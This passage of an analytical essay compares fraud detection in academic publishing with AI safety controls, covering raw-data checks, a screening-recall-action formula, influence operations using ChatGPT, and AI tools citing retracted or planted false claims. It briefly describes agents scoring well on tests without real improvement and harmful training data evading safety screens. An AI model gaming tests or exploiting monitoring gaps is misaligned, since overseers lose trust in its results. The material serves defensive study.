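Even with the rules, STOC received 1,665 submissions, according to its public list. The committee had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. There might have been many more without the rules, but nobody can tell from one year's figures. At 20 to 30 minutes each, 1,665 videos would run for 555 to 833 hours. Reviewers do not have to watch them, which keeps the committee's workload manageable but means some authors will prepare a talk that nobody sees.

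A test of understanding suits a field where reviewers can check the proof, but in laboratory science a fraudster could give a good talk about an experiment that never took place.

### Asking for the raw data

Raw data come closer than any other kind of provenance to showing whether a paper is true. They include the unprocessed images, instrument files and individual measurements behind a paper's graphs and tables. A reviewer who has them can repeat the analysis and look for copied values or impossible dates. The integrity check on the nine AI agents' papers could catch invented numbers only because the agents' records were available.

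Asking for raw data can help expose unreliable papers. In 2020 Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, the editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, reported that he had requested raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. The authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data were insufficient. The 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts were not necessarily fraudulent, since some authors may have kept poor records and others may have preferred a journal that asked for less. But a paper is hard to trust if its authors can't produce the data, whatever the reason.

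Authors can also invent the data they deposit, but timestamps and signatures from laboratory instruments would make this harder, especially if the laboratory deposited the files as it produced them rather than months later with the finished paper. A genuine record of the wrong sample would still pass these checks.

This measure also demands the most work and money from honest scientists. They have to organise and label files they never meant outsiders to see, and pay to store large sets of images. Medical researchers may be unable to publish patients' records, and would need a secure way to show them to a reviewer. Journals could limit the burden by requiring every laboratory to keep its raw files but asking to see them only when another check raises a doubt or the result could affect how doctors treat patients.

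## What does this record imply for detection as a safety control?

A safety control is a procedure meant to stop something harmful. An AI company might screen the messages people send to its models, or the text it trains them on. Many such controls include a detector. The record from journals suggests that improving the detector often achieves little, because the result also depends on how much material it screens and whether anyone acts on its warnings.

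### Screening, flagging and acting

The share of harmful items that a control stops is

share stopped = s × r × a

where s is the share of harmful items that go through screening, r is the detector's recall on those items, and a is the share of correctly flagged items that somebody acts on. If a publisher screens 90% of the fake papers it receives, the detector flags 80% of those, and editors act on half of the flagged ones, the control stops 36% of the fakes.

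By 2021 publishers had retracted or removed only 19% of the 243 known SCIgen papers. At that rate, 81% would have remained in place even if a perfect detector had screened every paper. Raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase the share stopped from 15% to 19%. Keeping recall at 80% but acting on 80% of the flagged papers would increase it from 15% to 64%.

The 19% probably underestimates a, because publishers may not have known about all the other papers. Publishers' willingness to act also varies far more than the recall of any good detector. Elsevier retracted 95% of the papers that the Problematic Paper Screener lists from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, but more than three years after the Pharmakon network case became public, publishers had retracted only three of the 120 papers linked to it.

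The three shares also affect one another. Suppose a safety team can investigate 100 warnings a week. On a strict setting, its detector flags 60 of the week's 100 harmful items and 40 innocent ones, and the team stops all 60. On a more sensitive setting, the detector flags 90 harmful items and 410 innocent ones. If the team picks 100 of these 500 warnings at random, it will stop only about 18 harmful items, even though recall has risen from 60% to 90%.

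### Will text detection keep working?

Some researchers expect better generators to defeat text detection. *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025), a blog post from the University of Cambridge, predicts that the arms race is "unlikely to end well" for anyone who relies on detecting AI-generated papers. The post offers no data, but good arguments support its position. No detector can separate texts that people and machines are equally likely to write, and the marker words in astronomy papers lost most of their strength between 2023 and 2026.

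Still, the best detectors in Epoch AI's test had trouble only when a model imitated a particular writer. The prediction has therefore begun to come true, but so far only for people who put some effort into their prompts.

Many people make no effort to hide their use of AI, which is the best argument for continuing to use text detection. According to R&D World, Cabanac's database of suspected undeclared AI use contains 1,054 examples, some with phrases such as "my knowledge cutoff" still in the text. Comparing papers can also provide evidence. James Heathers, who investigates errors in published research, found the same few mistakes in about 200 papers. One of those mistakes could be an accident, but 200 sets of authors are very unlikely to have made the same ones independently.

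A pattern found across many papers is hard to apply to a single one. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 15.8% of retracted papers in 2024 contained a word associated with language models, compared with 8.1% of published papers. The researchers treat the link as a hypothesis to test, since papers get retracted for many reasons. Even at face value, about one in 940 papers with such a word had been retracted, compared with one in 1,800 of all papers. Careless offenders are also the easiest to catch, so the record probably exaggerates how common they are.

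Others would check whether a text is true and how the people behind it behave, rather than who wrote it. This makes sense when most biomedical papers have had some AI help. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, which found that suspect papers had unusually many citations and few readers. Paper mills would produce this pattern if they arranged citations to papers that hardly anyone opens, and better prose would not hide it. But citations take time to build up, so this method finds fraud late. Other evidence of conduct, such as reviewers' reports or account records, is often private.

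### What exposed the influence campaigns?

Covert influence campaigns are a good test of these arguments because their operators have strong reasons to hide. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one event took place. A member of the European Parliament then responded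 to a Polish report about it.

The operators also ran a fake research centre, for which they hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. A detector that correctly classified those articles as human writing would have made the centre look more trustworthy.

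The published clues came from the accounts. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Their reports to superiors described what they were doing, but these were not entirely reliable, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

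Neither NPR nor Antoniuk says what first drew OpenAI's attention, so the reports may have started the investigation or only helped explain its findings. Either way, what the operators typed revealed them. The style of ChatGPT's answers did not help, and OpenAI did not need a detector to know that its own model had written them.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an earlier case in which operators used ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. For publishers, a rough equivalent is the reviewer records that led to Hindawi's first 511 retractions.

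The editors who published the Iranian campaign's articles had much less evidence to work with. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US–Iran conflict, and placed almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill thinks the AI-assisted language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept, which an Iranian campaign would have found harder to achieve a few years ago. A detector might have flagged some of the articles, but it could not have shown that the journalists were invented. Asking each new contributor for a video call would probably have been more effective.

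Banning the accounts did not remove the articles. By the time NPR published its story, Middle East Monitor had taken down the fake authors' pages, but posts by another fake author were still on Daily Kos. That American site has a section where anyone can post without prior review, though its rules forbid impersonation. OpenAI could act only on its own service, so removing the articles depended on editors elsewhere, much as PubPeer's volunteers depend on journals.

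Odd wording did provide evidence in another Russian case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published that August, describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. But the institute's website mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties.

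The phrase resembles a tortured phrase, because software had evidently failed to recognise a fixed expression. It suggested machine translation from a Slavic language, and OpenAI found that its own models had not generated the website's articles. The investigators also found that 34 of a sample of 36 articles were copies of work published elsewhere. One was by migration researchers, but the website attributed it to a professor of food science. Anyone could have discovered this by searching for the original, without determining whether a machine had written any of the text.

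The Burke Institute campaign reached few people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings for the October cases on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads:

| Campaign | Main method | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin America | Impersonation, planted stories and a research centre with human staff | 5 |
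| Iranian, articles | Articles under invented names in real outlets | 4 |
| Russian, Burke Institute | Copied articles, promoted with AI-written posts | low 3 |
| Iranian, comments | Batches of AI-written social media comments | 2 |

The campaigns that depended most on mass-produced text spread least. This rests on only four ratings, but OpenAI reports the same pattern across the 30 campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years. Campaigns that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A detector good at finding bulk AI text may therefore be best at catching the least harmful campaigns.

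Account records also have a serious gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of it. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with any AI company. OpenAI might therefore recognise nearly every campaign it sees and still miss most campaigns, because s is low.

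### Do fraudulent papers affect AI systems' answers?

An AI system can pick up a false claim from a paper in its training data, or find the paper online while answering a question. Most of the evidence about this comes from studies of retracted papers. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes, so these studies measure the influence of all discredited research, not only fraud.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly labelled the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. In a test of 34,070 sound articles, they wrongly labelled only 55 as retracted. Checking papers with such a model therefore gives almost no protection against bad research, although it rarely discredits sound work.

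*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* found that none of nine free AI tools handled retracted papers reliably, although internet access should help by letting a system look for retraction notices. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of 15 correctly. Three tools marketed specifically for scientific work did particularly badly, and none produced a fully correct set of answers.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek may have failed to find the retracted papers rather than filtered them out, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question. The questions steered the systems towards discredited research, so ordinary users would presumably get such answers less often.

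Experiments with invented facts show cause and effect more clearly, because no real source could have supplied them. Scientists made up a condition called bixonimania, and in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine. Some chatbots mentioned it when people asked only about discoloured eyelids.

In a newer experiment, researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). Most of the other topics the researchers tried were not picked up, so planting a false claim can work but is far from certain to.

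A developer could fairly easily use a public list of retractions to remove retracted papers from its training data. But this filter would miss every paper that publishers had failed to retract. In 2021 it would have let through all 197 SCIgen papers that were still online without a warning. Checking for the fingerprints of known generators as well would catch those papers, but not a fabricated study written in normal prose. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass a safety screen, so the problem is not limited to false facts.

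Some people avoid the problem by using only older text. *Fake papers abound in the literature* mentions Wordfreq, a dataset of word frequencies. Its maintainers announced in 2024 that they would stop updating it because generative AI had polluted their sources. A cut-off date keeps out chatbot text, but not older fakes such as SCIgen papers and spun copies.

### When research outruns its reviewers

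Text detection is almost useless when a laboratory uses AI agents to do its research, because everyone already knows that a machine wrote the reports. They need to find out whether the reports are right.

The number of reports could grow very quickly. In *A new type of paper mill*, the mathematician Dolores-Cuenca (2026) imagines a group that trains one program to produce important mathematical questions and others to answer them. Even if the programs solved only a small percentage of the questions, the group could mass-produce papers. This scenario is hypothetical, and it concerns the field where automatic checking is easiest. In other fields, reviewers who can check 100 papers a week can read everything when 100 arrive, but only 1% when 10,000 do. Better reviewers would raise r but leave s at 1%.

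An automatic test can remove this limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Standard tests scored each attempt, so the agents could try many ideas without waiting for a person to read about them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

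The success depended on behaviour that a test could measure. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated research can be dangerous where people judge the results, because flawed judgement lets errors through. An agent may also find a way to score well without making the model safer. The team guarded against this by checking the methods in longer conversations and on a test the agents had not used.

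Where no such test exists, reviewers can at least estimate how much of the work is wrong by auditing a random sample. If they check 300 reports and find no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, whether the agents wrote 10,000 reports or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 flawed reports, and the audit would probably miss a handful of deliberately misleading ones.

A laboratory could also use a result only after a person or a reliable test has confirmed it, whereas journals normally leave a published paper in place until somebody acts against it. A shortage of reviewers would then slow the research without letting more errors through. Because of this delay, it makes sense to reserve the rule for results that would change how the laboratory trains its models or decides whether to release them.

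### Where the comparison with journals breaks down

Papers stay public, so investigators get many chances to catch machine-generated ones, sometimes years after publication, but a deceptive message can do harm as soon as somebody reads it. An AI company can search its stored conversations again with a better detector and ban the accounts it finds, but that won't undo a school event that has already happened.

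The formula for the share stopped has no measure of time, so it does not capture this difference. Hindawi retracted papers an average of 526 days after publishing them, which still protected later readers. A warning that came 526 days after a fraudulent message would be nearly useless to its recipient. Controls on messages therefore need high recall on the first attempt and someone ready to act immediately, and the journals' record offers little evidence that either is achievable.

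The people trying to evade a safety control may also differ from those who faked papers. Many fake-paper authors wanted a publication for their CV, and they kept using SCIgen for years after publishers had free software to catch it. A government running an influence campaign has more money and more reason to change its methods, so a detector would probably catch a smaller share of its text than of fake papers.

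The record also cannot show how many fakes the journals missed, because it contains only those that somebody caught. Comparing two detection methods can give an estimate of the total, but only if the fakes that one method misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Suppose one method finds 200 fakes, another finds 150, and 100 papers are on both lists. The second method caught half of the fakes that the first one found. If it also caught half of all fakes, there must be 300 in total. But if another 1,000 well-written fakes escaped both methods, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 300.

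AI companies can measure part of a control's miss rate more directly by planting harmful examples among ordinary material and counting how many the control catches. A journal could do the same with fake manuscripts, but this would take up volunteer reviewers' time, and they might object unless they had agreed to a test beforehand. Planted examples measure the miss rate only for tricks the testers thought of.
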